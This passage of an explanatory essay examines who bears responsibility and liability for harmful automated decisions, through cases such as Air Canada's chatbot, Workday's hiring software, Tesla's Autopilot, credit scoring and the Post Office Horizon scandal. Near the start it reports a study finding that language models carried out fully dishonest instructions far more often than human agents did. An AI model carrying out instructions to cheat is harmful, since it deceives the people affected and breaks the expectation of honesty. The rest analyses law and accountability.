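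Being able to shift blame may also change what people ask machines to do. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Nils Köbis and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reports 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants. In the main task, people reported die rolls and earned more for higher numbers. About 95 per cent were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. Others had a machine report for them. Honesty fell when they gave the machine explicit rules, fell further when they chose the data it would learn from, and dropped to between 12 and 16 per cent when they only set a dial between accuracy and profit.

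The dial let participants get a dishonest result without telling the machine to lie. When people instead wrote instructions in ordinary language, they did not always ask machines to cheat more often than they asked other people. But language models carried out fully dishonest instructions far more often than human agents did. Explicit prohibitions reduced this compliance but usually did not eliminate it.

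The study used die rolls for small stakes, which is very different from running a welfare agency, but it points to a weakness in Matthias's account. He treats the loss of control as something that happens to programmers as their methods advance. The participants with the dial had given up detailed control and gained deniability, and most of them used it to cheat. When an insurer or minister says that nobody could have known what a system would do, it is reasonable to ask whether they preferred not to know, because a person who deliberately stays ignorant is usually to blame for the consequences.

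### Where nobody was to blame, and where nobody asked

In each of the major failures described so far, somebody had both the knowledge and the authority to act differently, so none was a true responsibility gap. Ofqual and ministers had discussed the risks to individual pupils before results day, and Robodebt's officials had legal advice that averaging might be unlawful. In Michigan, people decided that a mismatch in the records would count as fraud. Australia's government deliberately removed the assessors' power of override. Cigna's managers could see how quickly their doctors were signing denials. Most of the people who could have acted differently faced little or no penalty.

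The false match that led to Robert Williams's arrest is a partial exception. Nobody could have predicted that the software would pick his photograph, but the detectives disregarded the printed warning, and their department let them. The Dutch scandal is harder to classify. Tax officials, ministers, members of parliament and judges each contributed to a rule that ruined families, and many could say that another institution had approved it. This is an extreme case of the problem of many hands, in which the total blame is great but most individuals perhaps bear only a modest share. But the managers who ignored Sandra Palmen's memo are easy to identify.

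True responsibility gaps are more likely in systems that work well. A careful hospital might use a tool that outperforms its doctors but still makes a mistake. The veterans' department might speed up thousands of claims with software that misses one faint scan despite reasonable checks. In either case, the person harmed may have nobody to blame. Such cases rarely lead to a royal commission or a front-page story, so they seldom appear in lists of famous failures, and nobody knows how common they are.

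## Who pays when an automated decision causes harm?

When a careful hospital's software misses a patient's cancer, she may have nobody to blame, but she still needs money to live on while she is ill. A court can sometimes order a company to pay her without finding that anyone there behaved badly. Her chances depend on which type of legal claim she brings, and most of the available types predate the software.

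### What a claimant has to prove

| Legal route | What she must prove | Why software makes this hard |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The defendant owed her a duty of care, was careless, and so caused her loss | The developer holds the test records, and each company in the chain can point to another's carelessness |
| Product liability | A product was defective, and the defect injured her or damaged her property | Legislators wrote many of these laws for physical goods, and a learned model may have no identifiable faulty part |
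| Discrimination law | She was treated worse because of a trait such as race, or a practice put her group at a significant disadvantage | She sees her own rejection but not other people's scores |
| Agency | The company that harmed her was doing a job the defendant had delegated to it, or the reverse | Vendor and customer each say the other decides, and she cannot see how they set up the software |
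| Consumer and contract law | A business misled her or broke a promise, and she lost money as a result | She needs a record of what it told her, and people who apply for jobs or benefits are rarely customers |
| Claims against the state | A public body broke a duty or violated a right for which the law allows damages | The state may be immune, and an unlawful decision does not always lead to compensation |

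The type of software can matter in a negligence claim. Suppose a clinic's program misses a tumour. The patient must show what a careful developer would have done differently, and that this would have found the tumour in time. If the program applies a hand-written rule, her expert can read the rule and work out what a correct one would have produced. If the program learned from data, the expert may have to retrain it to see what a correct version would have produced, which requires data that only the developer has.

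Courts in England and the United States rarely award negligence damages for purely financial loss between strangers, which is the kind of loss a wrong benefits decision or credit score usually causes. Contract claims avoid this problem. The families suing UnitedHealth, for example, could go ahead partly because the insurer's documents had promised that medical staff would make the decisions.

### An airline and its chatbot

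In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. It replied that customers could claim the discount up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket. The chatbot linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel, and Air Canada refused him a refund. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024), British Columbia's small-claims tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

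Moffatt had to prove negligent misrepresentation, which required showing that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care and carelessly made a misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on it and suffered a loss as a result. Moffatt's evidence was unusually good because it included a screenshot and an email in which an Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot's words were misleading. Rivers saw no reason why a customer should check one part of a company's website against another.

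Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers summed this up as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. He called it "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its site. Reports of the case often attribute his summary to the airline.

Air Canada did not tell the tribunal how the chatbot worked. The conversation took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the chatbot may have followed a script. The result would have been the same whether or not it did. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, Sookman (2024) describes the decision as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools.

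The Air Canada case is a weaker precedent than its fame suggests. Small-claims decisions do not bind other courts, and the employee who represented Air Canada did not produce the contract terms the airline wanted to rely on. The case was also easy to decide because it involved one company, one false statement and a loss easily calculated from the fares.

### Can a vendor be liable as the employer's agent?

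Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's recruitment software, and that all of them turned him down. One rejection arrived at 1.50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied. He sued Workday instead of the employers, so he had to show that laws against discrimination by employers also applied to their software supplier.

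In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let part of the plaintiff's lawsuit proceed. Federal employment discrimination statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agent. Lin held that a company becomes an agent if employers delegate a traditional part of hiring to it, such as rejecting candidates, whether a person or a program does the work.

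At the hearing, Lin had asked about a hypothetical vendor that sells employers a tool secretly designed to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know about the screening to be liable for intentional discrimination. Lin wrote that if the vendor were not liable either, apparently nobody would be.

She also said that a spreadsheet's maker is not an agent if an employer uses the spreadsheet to sort applicants by birth date and remove everyone over 40, because the employer chose the rule. Lin mentioned machine learning when she explained why Workday was different, but her reasoning does not seem to depend on it. One of the precedents she relied on concerned an outside administrator that calculated pensions with ordinary mortality tables, which gave women smaller pensions. A vendor that writes a fixed formula for rejecting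 candidates could therefore be an agent too.

Lin dismissed the claim that Workday had discriminated on purpose. Mobley's main remaining claim was disparate impact, which covers practices that disadvantage one group, whether or not the harm was intended. He must show a significant disparity, identify the practice responsible, and prove that it caused the disparity. Lin had to assume at that stage that his factual allegations were true, so she did not decide whether the software discriminates. Workday denies that it does, and a spokesperson quoted in ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’* said the tools make no hiring decisions and that customers keep full control.

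In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed people over 40 to join the age claim as a group. Workday had told the court that its system was used to reject about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period, according to Labor and Employment Law Insights. In March 2026 Lin rejected Workday's argument that the federal age discrimination statute does not protect job applicants, HR Dive reported. The lawyers Gerald Maatman, Adam Brown and Elizabeth Underwood write in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that her June ruling held that an agent is directly liable for its own conduct under California law, so the claimants need not first prove a case against each employer.

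Claimants have found it harder to get evidence. As Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, a magistrate judge ruled in May 2026 that Workday could withhold its bias-testing data. Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice, so legal privilege protected both. The judge also found that Workday did not control its customers' applicant data and could not be made to produce it, though some of those customers had told the claimants to ask Workday. The ruling gives companies a reason to run their bias tests through their lawyers, which would keep the best evidence of discrimination from claimants.

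On 10 November 2026, Workday asked Judge Lin to break up the group suing over age discrimination, which more than 15,000 people had joined, and to stop other applicants from suing as a class. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company argues that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of these people. It says that the features differ, that each customer chooses which to switch on, and that the data the claimants obtained do not include applicants' ages. Lin is due to hear the motions on 9 March 2027.

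Some of these points are strong, because a person whom the software never scored has no claim. A weaker one is Workday's observation that the claimants describe the same rejection or silence from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from the nearly 500 that had not. Most job applications fail anyway, so the similarity is little evidence of whether the features made failure more likely for older people. If Workday wins these motions, each applicant would have to sue alone over a lost job, and few could afford the experts.

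Applicants also have less government help than when the case began. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces these laws, had supported Mobley. In April 2025 President Trump ordered it to stop using disparate impact in its enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. Private claimants can still bring disparate impact claims, but they lack the agency's investigative powers.

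European law helps a claimant who faces an opaque system more. In 1989, in a case about the Danish company Danfoss, the European Court of Justice held that if employees could not understand a pay system and women earned less on average across a fairly large group, the employer had to prove that the system did not discriminate. The same reasoning could apply to a secret hiring score, but somebody would still have to collect the averages. In 2012 the court held that Galina Meister, an engineer whom a German company had turned down twice, had no right to know whether the company had hired someone else, but that a company's refusal to disclose anything could count against it.

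### A jury divides the fault

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Florida with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked car. The collision killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Autopilot uses machine learning to interpret the road and can steer and adjust speed, but the driver is supposed to keep watching.

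Angulo and the family of Benavides Leon sued Tesla over the car's design and warnings. Their lawyers argued that Tesla had exaggerated what Autopilot could do, and McGee testified that it had "failed him", according to Tesla North's *Tesla Appeals $243 Million Autopilot Crash Verdict* (2025). In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67 per cent at fault and Tesla 33 per cent.

The jury put the victims' losses at US$129 million, according to MoneyOval's *Tesla appeals $243 million payout, calls damages excessive in Autopilot case*. Tesla's one-third share came to about US$42.6 million. The jury added US$200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant rather than compensate the victim, bringing Tesla's total to roughly US$243 million. In Florida, defendants generally pay only their own share, so Tesla did not owe the other US$86.4 million of the victims' losses.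 Few drivers could pay that much, so when a jury shifts fault from a company to an ordinary person, the victims may lose much of their compensation.

Tesla's appeal was still pending in late 2026. When it challenged the verdict, the company said, "Auto manufacturers do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers." The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla's conduct was not reprehensible enough to deserve punishment. Business groups also object that the jury judged a 2019 car by later standards, according to NetChoice, a technology trade association that joined their brief.

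The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the verdict against Tesla or at least cap punitive damages at three times compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The cap would reduce the award only if it were based on Tesla's share of the compensatory damages, which would limit punitive damages to about US$128 million. Three times the victims' full losses would be US$387 million, well above what the jury awarded.

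After the Uber crash in Tempe, prosecutors charged only Rafaela Vasquez, the operator. A civil jury can hold both the driver and the company responsible, as the Miami jury did, even though it put most of the blame on the driver. If the appeals court upholds the liability finding but cuts the punitive damages, makers will still have reason to design for distracted drivers.

### Europe's new rules for defective software

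Lawyers argued for decades about whether the EU's 1985 Product Liability Directive covered software. A revised directive, adopted in 2024, explicitly covers it. The new rules apply to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and earlier products stay under the old rules. Unlike the AI Act, the revised directive treats machine learning and fixed formulas the same. Free, open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it commercially.

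The claimant need not prove carelessness. She must show that the product was less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires, and that the defect caused her harm. If she presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court must presume a defect in three situations:

- The company fails to disclose the evidence.
- The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm.
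- The product obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use.

If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the injured person only has to show that a defect, or its causal link to the injury, is likely. The company can then try to prove otherwise. It also remains liable for defects that its own updates introduce, and it cannot use a contract to avoid liability to the injured person.

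Unlike Florida law, the directive requires the maker to pay the victim the full amount when a defect and another person's carelessness together cause an injury. The maker must then try to recover part of it from the other person. On the Miami jury's figures, a maker in Tesla's position would have owed the whole US$129 million, but no punitive damages.

These rules will help people injured by a surgical robot or self-driving car. They cover death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and the loss of private data. They don't cover purely financial loss, breaches of privacy or discrimination. Someone in Mobley's position could not use them, nor could a pupil who lost a university place or a Dutch parent who had to repay a year's childcare benefit. If the demand had made that parent clinically depressed, the rules would cover that kind of harm,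 but she might still have no claim, because a model that a tax authority builds for its own use is probably not a commercial product.

The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, could have reached more of these cases. It would have applied to claims that require proof of fault, for any harm that national law compensates. A rejected applicant could have asked a court to order disclosure of evidence about a high-risk hiring system. If she proved that the company had broken a relevant duty of care, the court could in some circumstances have presumed that the breach caused the system's output.

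In February 2025 the European Commission announced that it would withdraw its proposed AI Liability Directive because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" on it. Several governments and many companies thought the law unnecessary alongside the AI Act and the new product rules, and the Commission was trying to reduce regulation generally. Axel Voss, who led the European Parliament's work on the proposal, wanted to keep it so that victims would not face different rules in each country. That same week, the American vice-president, JD Vance, attacked European technology rules in a speech in Paris. Critics suspected American pressure, which the Commission denied.

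The proposal was modest, since claimants would still have had to show fault, but it would have helped some of the people whom the product rules leave out. Those people can still claim compensation for financial loss and distress under data protection law if they can prove that someone broke that law and that the breach harmed them.

### Deciding in advance who answers

Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This blocks the simplest legal version of Matthias's argument about learning machines. The claimant still has to prove her case, and the defendant can still argue that someone else was at fault or that it could not have foreseen the harm. Companies may therefore argue that the harm was unforeseeable, which raises the same question about control.

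Connecticut has a narrower rule for employers. A law in force since October 2026 bars them from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026).

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government must authorise a car before it can legally drive itself, and a company must take responsibility for how it drives. This company, which the Act calls the authorised self-driving entity, will usually be the carmaker or the software developer. The regulator can fine the company or suspend the car's authorisation. Managers can be prosecuted if the company gives the regulator false safety information or withholds it.

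The person in the driving seat is called the user-in-charge. While the car is driving itself, she commits no offence if it speeds or runs a red light. She remains responsible for matters such as insurance, and becomes responsible for the driving again if the car signals her to take over and allows her enough time.

Under an earlier statute, from 2018, if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim first and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer or anyone else at fault. The victim does not have to find the defect in the software, and insurers are much better placed than an injured cyclist to spend years arguing with a carmaker over sensor data.

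The government planned to have the 2024 Act fully working in the second half of 2027, so courts have not yet tested it. It would not have protected Vasquez or McGee, because the immunity covers only authorised self-driving cars. Someone using a system like Autopilot, which requires constant attention, is still legally the driver. The Act also restricts companies from marketing such systems as self-driving in Britain. In the Miami case, the victims' lawyers had similarly complained that Tesla exaggerated what Autopilot could do.

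A legislature could use the same model for welfare or hiring software, naming a body to pay first and recover the money from others later. It would work less well there because the harm is less visible than a car crash, and a rejected applicant may never learn that software scored her.

### Governments, contracts and insurance

Even a strong claim may fail if the defendant is a government. In the United States, people generally cannot sue a state for damages unless it has agreed to be sued or the law makes an exception. Officials are usually immune from personal claims unless they violated a clearly established right. The federal government accepts liability for some of its employees' negligence but not for policy choices, and adopting a risky algorithm might count as a policy choice. English courts can cancel an unlawful decision, but they do not award damages merely because it was unlawful.

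These protections exist partly because taxpayers pay the damages and because fear of lawsuits could stop officials from making reasonable decisions. Those reasons are weaker when a government has demanded money people did not owe. The Robodebt and Michigan victims won settlements, but only after years of litigation.

Companies limit their liability mainly through contracts. Suppose a council pays a developer £50,000 a year for software that wrongly cuts 500 people's payments by £2,000 each. The contract, as is common, caps the developer's liability at one year's fees. If the council pays back the full £1 million, it can recover only £50,000 from the developer. The claimants never signed the contract, so it does not prevent them from suing the developer, but a negligence claim would probably fail because their loss is purely financial.

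Insurance affects whether a liable company can pay. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for harm connected with generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion that applies to almost any use of AI. A small clinic with such an exclusion in its policy could lose a patient's lawsuit and go bankrupt before the patient received anything. Other insurers, including Munich Re, sell cover for AI that performs worse than promised.

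A hand-written formula would probably not count as AI under these exclusions. A company could therefore be insured against errors in such a formula but not against the same errors in a learned model.

### Would strict liability keep useful systems off the market?

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. Tesla's supporters warn that large awards discourage innovation and can make consumers less safe. For example, if a hospital's doctors would misdiagnose 900 of 10,000 patients and its software would misdiagnose 600, awards that deterred the hospital from using the software would lead to 300 more misdiagnoses.

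Suppose each mistake costs a patient £100,000, and a tenth of the doctors' 900 mistakes are negligent. Under ordinary negligence law, the hospital pays £9 million for those 90 mistakes. If it is strictly liable for all 600 of the software's mistakes, it pays £60 million. The hospital would therefore save £51 million by keeping the doctors' method, even though it harms more people.

Patients' losses come to £90 million with the doctors and £60 million with the software, whoever pays for them. If the hospital had to pay for every misdiagnosis, whether a person or a program made it, the software would be the cheaper choice. The problem comes from treating a machine's mistakes more strictly than a person's. Europe's product rules also don't make a company pay for every error. A diagnostic tool that outperforms doctors and comes with honest warnings may not be defective just because it is sometimes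 wrong.

Evidence from medicine supports both sides. The economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo studied companies that supplied plastics for medical implants and faced a surge of lawsuits around 1990 over products that others had made. Large suppliers withdrew, and innovation in implants fell. A company that supplies a language model for thousands of other firms' products is in a similar position, since it earns little from each use but could face a large claim over any one. But another study by Galasso and Luo found that American states that limited the liability of doctors and hospitals had fewer new patents for medical devices. One likely reason is that doctors with less to fear from lawsuits have less incentive to buy safer equipment.

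One possible compromise is a compensation fund like the one the United States has for vaccine injuries. Lawsuits drove several American vaccine manufacturers out of the market in the 1980s, and in 1986 Congress created a fund, paid for by a small tax on each dose, that compensates people for certain injuries without proof of fault. A similar fund could compensate the hospital's 600 patients even if nobody had done anything wrong. But if every developer paid the same tax, a careless one would pay no more than a careful one, so the fund would need to charge more for systems that caused more harm.

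## How can a person challenge an automated decision?

Suing for compensation takes years, and most people wronged by an automated decision first want it changed. For that, they have to find out that software was involved, get the reasons, and reach someone with the authority to change the result. If they are refused, they can appeal and then go to court.

A person can get stuck at any of these points. Some American defendants never learn of a face match, and some older Australians had assessors who could not change a result.

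### How many people appeal?

The best figures come from American health insurance. Insurers that sell plans on HealthCare.gov, the federal website for people who buy their own cover, must report how many claims they deny. KFF, a health research organisation, reports in *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) that these insurers denied about 85 million in-network claims in 2024, or 19 per cent of those they received. Patients appealed to the insurer at least 262,982 times, or about three times for every thousand denials. Insurers upheld 66 per cent of the appealed denials. At least 5,881 cases then went to an independent reviewer.

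So out of 100,000 denials, about 310 led to an appeal, insurers reversed roughly 100, and seven reached an outsider.

These figures cover all denials, by people and programs, and nobody publishes separate figures for the automated ones. Some denials also don't hurt the patient, who has no reason to appeal when, for example, a hospital has accidentally billed twice. A quarter of the reasons insurers gave were administrative, such as a duplicate claim or missing information, and only 5 per cent concerned medical necessity. But some patients don't appeal because they don't know their rights. In a 2023 KFF survey, only 40 per cent of insured adults believed they had a legal right to take a denial to a government agency or an independent medical expert, and 51 per cent were unsure.

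As with UnitedHealth's denials, the success rate on appeal is not the error rate for all denials. But even if the denials nobody appealed were wrong only a tenth as often as appealed denials were reversed, at 3.4 per cent, about 2.9 million of them would have been wrong. Insurers reversed fewer than 100,000 denials on appeal.

### Europe's rule against decisions by software alone

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. When an organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must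 at least let the person have a human intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision.

Article 22 of the GDPR covers fixed formulas as well as machine learning, so it applies to simple systems that fall outside the AI Act. Its weakness is that it covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If one company calculates a score and another company's staff send the rejection letter, each can say that it did not make a solely automated decision.

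SCHUFA, a German credit agency, uses statistical methods to predict how likely people are to repay a loan. A lender refused a woman, whom the court papers call OQ, a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to send her the data it held on her and to delete some entries that she said were wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and outlined its method, but it called the individual factors and their weights a trade secret. It also argued that its customers made the actual decisions.

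The Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) rejected that division of labour. It held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives the score "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a bank almost always refused the loan when a consumer's score was too low. If only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have owed OQ an explanation, and the bank would have owed her one it could not give, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

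The judges also held that Article 22 is a prohibition, so it applies even if the person affected never invokes it.

The ruling did not ban credit scoring, because a national law may authorise it, and the judges sent the case back to Germany to settle whether one did. They also did not define "strongly". The ruling covers a score that nearly always leads to a refusal, but the child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County would be a harder case, because staff there often disregarded the risk score. In 2020 Ofqual claimed that its formula made no automated decisions because teachers had supplied the rankings. That claim looks weaker after the ruling.

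### What an explanation must contain

In a second case, an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her insufficiently creditworthy. The country's data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic behind the assessment. The agency challenged the order in court and lost in October 2019. It then gave CK no further information, and the city of Vienna, which was supposed to enforce the judgment, decided that she had already been told enough. Yet the information she had received suggested that her credit standing was very good, which was inconsistent with the refusal.

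She sued again, and the Vienna court asked an expert what the agency had to disclose to her. He listed her data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different people got the same value. He also wanted a list of scores that the agency had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

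The Court of Justice of the European Union took a different approach in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), confirming that people have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The agency has to explain concisely and in plain language, however complicated its system is. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step does not satisfy the right, because an ordinary person could not follow it. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far a change in their data would have changed the result. Such an explanation could read, "with two more years at your address, you would have passed".

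An agency can no longer refuse access simply by claiming a trade secret. It must show the disputed material to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. Under the judgment, Austria cannot apply a law that normally ruled out access in such cases.

The suggested kind of explanation helps with some faults more than others. Ms Smith-Jones, the invented benefit claimant, would see the problem at once if told that she would have been paid without the hyphen in her name. A Robodebt victim who was told that she would have owed less on a lower annual income would have learned something true, but not that the department was averaging her income. The requirement to explain the principles actually applied should cover the averaging, but only if the agency is honest about them, and CK's experience shows why the expert wanted a way to check. CK also had to wait more than five years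 after winning in Austria before the European judges settled what explanation she was owed, and few people would persist that long over a phone contract.

### Britain's looser rule

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced it with four new articles, 22A to 22D, which have applied to decisions since 5 February 2026. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the lawyer Erskine-Fox sums up the regulator's view of the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards".

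In the EU, an employer may let software reject job applicants with no human involved only if it fits one of the three exceptions, for example by showing that the automation is necessary for a contract. In Britain, an employer may generally do this if it gives applicants information about the decision and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

An organisation still cannot fully automate a significant decision that uses sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnic origin, unless the individual has explicitly consented, or a contract or law requires the decision and there is a substantial public interest. It also cannot fully automate a significant decision if it relies on "recognised legitimate interests", a new ground for using personal data without consent.

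The Act treats a decision as automated, and so subject to these rules, if there was "no meaningful human involvement". On its face, that should include a denial that a doctor signs in 1.2 seconds. The Act does not define "meaningful", but ministers can make regulations, with Parliament's approval, that specify whether a particular kind of involvement is meaningful. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, consulted on draft guidance until 29 May 2026, according to Freeths' *ICO consults on updated automated decision making and profiling guidance*.

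The security services have an easier test. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence the outcome, so a decision doesn't count if an officer could step in, even one who never does. The police can withhold the four safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, but they must then reconsider the decision with meaningful human involvement. The person concerned may never know about the original decision or the reconsideration.

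The British approach is defensible because the old exceptions already allowed plenty of automation with similar safeguards, and a ban on purely automated decisions tempts organisations to add a reviewer who only signs off on them. But three of the four British safeguards help only people who use them, and the American insurance figures suggest that few will. The European prohibition also protects people who do nothing, at least where a regulator enforces it. Since 19 June 2026, British organisations have also had to follow statutory rules for handling data protection complaints (Travers Smith, *UK's data protection reforms take effect*), which may make the first step easier.

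### Due process in American courts

The United States has no national equivalent of Article 22, but its constitution forbids governments to take away a person's liberty or property without due process of law. Courts count a benefit that someone is legally entitled to as property. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that officials must offer a hearing before they stop welfare payments. A hearing is of little use if nobody can explain the calculation, and that problem was the central issue in three well-known cases. All three involved conventional statistics, as far as anyone outside the companies could tell.

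Idaho's Medicaid programme pays for support that lets adults with developmental disabilities live at home. A formula set each person's budget. In 2011 many budgets fell, some steeply, and the state's letters did not explain why. When people asked, the state called the formula a trade secret. Lawyers from the American Civil Liberties Union sued and obtained it. It was a spreadsheet, and the people who built it had discarded about two-thirds of the past records because of errors and gaps. In 2016 federal judge Lynn Winmill ruled in *K.W. v. Armstrong* that the formula was too unreliable to satisfy due process and that the state's notices were inadequate. A settlement covering about 4,000 people required the state to build a new formula and explain its results.

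Houston's school district used a score called EVAAS to judge how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results, and it aimed to remove most of those who scored badly. The SAS Institute, a software company, calculated the scores and kept the method secret, so neither the teachers nor the district could check them. The district also admitted that it could not easily correct one teacher's score, because a correction would change other teachers' scores. In 2017 a federal magistrate judge, Stephen Smith, let the teachers' due process claim go to trial. He did not order SAS to publish its method, reasoning that if a public body cannot dismiss people fairly with a secret formula, it should stop using the formula for dismissals. The district settled that autumn and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not verify.

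Eric Loomis had less success challenging his sentence in Wisconsin, where he had pleaded guilty to fleeing the police and driving a car without its owner's permission. The judge, who sentenced him to six years in prison, had a report from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending. It rated him as high risk. Loomis objected that he could not test the score because the company kept the weights secret. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence because he could check the answers that went into the score and the judge had other grounds for the sentence. The court also said that future reports must warn judges about the tool's limits, including its secrecy and doubts about its accuracy for minority defendants, and that a score must not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long.

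The Wisconsin court relied on the judge as a check on the tool, a safeguard missing in Idaho and Houston. This had some basis, since the Wisconsin judge in the Dane County trial often went against a different formula's advice. But Detroit's detectives also had a printed warning, and they still arrested Robert Williams. Loomis could have corrected a wrong answer about his past, but he had no way to show that the tool gave a correct answer too much weight.

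Due process is also limited in scope. It binds governments, not private insurers or employers, and a job applicant has no property interest in a job she never got.

### The Post Office and the computer that was always right

Software is hardest to challenge for a defendant in a criminal trial. From 1999 the British Post Office installed Horizon, an accounting system from Fujitsu, in its branches. Horizon was ordinary bookkeeping software with no statistical model. Its bugs sometimes made a branch appear to be short of cash. The Post Office demanded the missing money from subpostmasters, the self-employed people who run local branches, and prosecuted many of them itself. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people of theft, fraud or false accounting on evidence from Horizon.

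English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) summarises this as "the computer is always right", unless someone can show otherwise. Until its repeal took effect in 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required prosecutors to show that a computer had been working properly before they could use its records. The Post Office wanted the requirement removed, according to the Law Gazette, and the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repeal in 1997.

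A hypothetical example shows what is wrong with the presumption. Suppose 12,000 branches each produce accounts every month, and the software gets 99.9 per cent of them right. That leaves 144 wrong accounts a year. If half of these show a false shortfall, 72 honest people appear to have lost money. If another 50 people really have stolen money, the software caused most of the unexplained shortfalls, even though it almost always works. A court needs to know how likely the computer is to be wrong when an account doesn't balance, which differs from how often it is wrong overall.

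A defendant could rebut the presumption by producing evidence of a fault, but the Post Office and Fujitsu held the error logs and transaction records containing that evidence. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, faced a shortfall of about £74,000. Her lawyers repeatedly asked for more of Horizon's records, and judges refused to stop the trial over the missing records. A jury convicted her in 2010, and she went to prison while pregnant. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction in 2021, along with 38 others. It found that the Post Office had failed to investigate and disclose Horizon's problems and had in effect tried to reverse the burden of proof, much as Robodebt did with debts.

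The presumption was only one of the causes. Many subpostmasters pleaded guilty to false accounting, often to avoid a charge of theft, so no court examined the software in their cases. In Misra's case, the prosecution did call a Fujitsu engineer to defend Horizon. Under the old section 69, someone like him would probably have signed a certificate that the system was working. Restoring the section would therefore have helped her only if the defence had also had access to the records and an expert to read them.

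### The state of reform in 2026

The government asked for evidence on the presumption in January 2025. PROBabLE Futures (2025), a group of academics, proposed dividing software into complex probabilistic systems, semi-automated tools and regulated rule-based devices, and examining the first kind most closely. They also wanted to move the burden of proof to the prosecution. Their ranking by complexity is sensible for a probabilistic face match, but Horizon was rule-based and innocent people still went to prison because of it. A breathalyser also follows fixed rules, but it deserves more trust because a regulator tests it.

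In February 2026, Shami Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, proposed in the House of Lords to bring back section 69, according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). Her milder version in March would have abolished the presumption but let courts accept computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody could reasonably challenge it, or if the court was satisfied that it was reliable. Parallel Parliament also records that Lord Arbuthnot, a long-standing campaigner for the subpostmasters, read out a minister's letter on other countries' rules. According to the letter, France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, Germany requires formal tests, and India has a strict process of authentication. He said that courts in these countries had "not ground to a halt".

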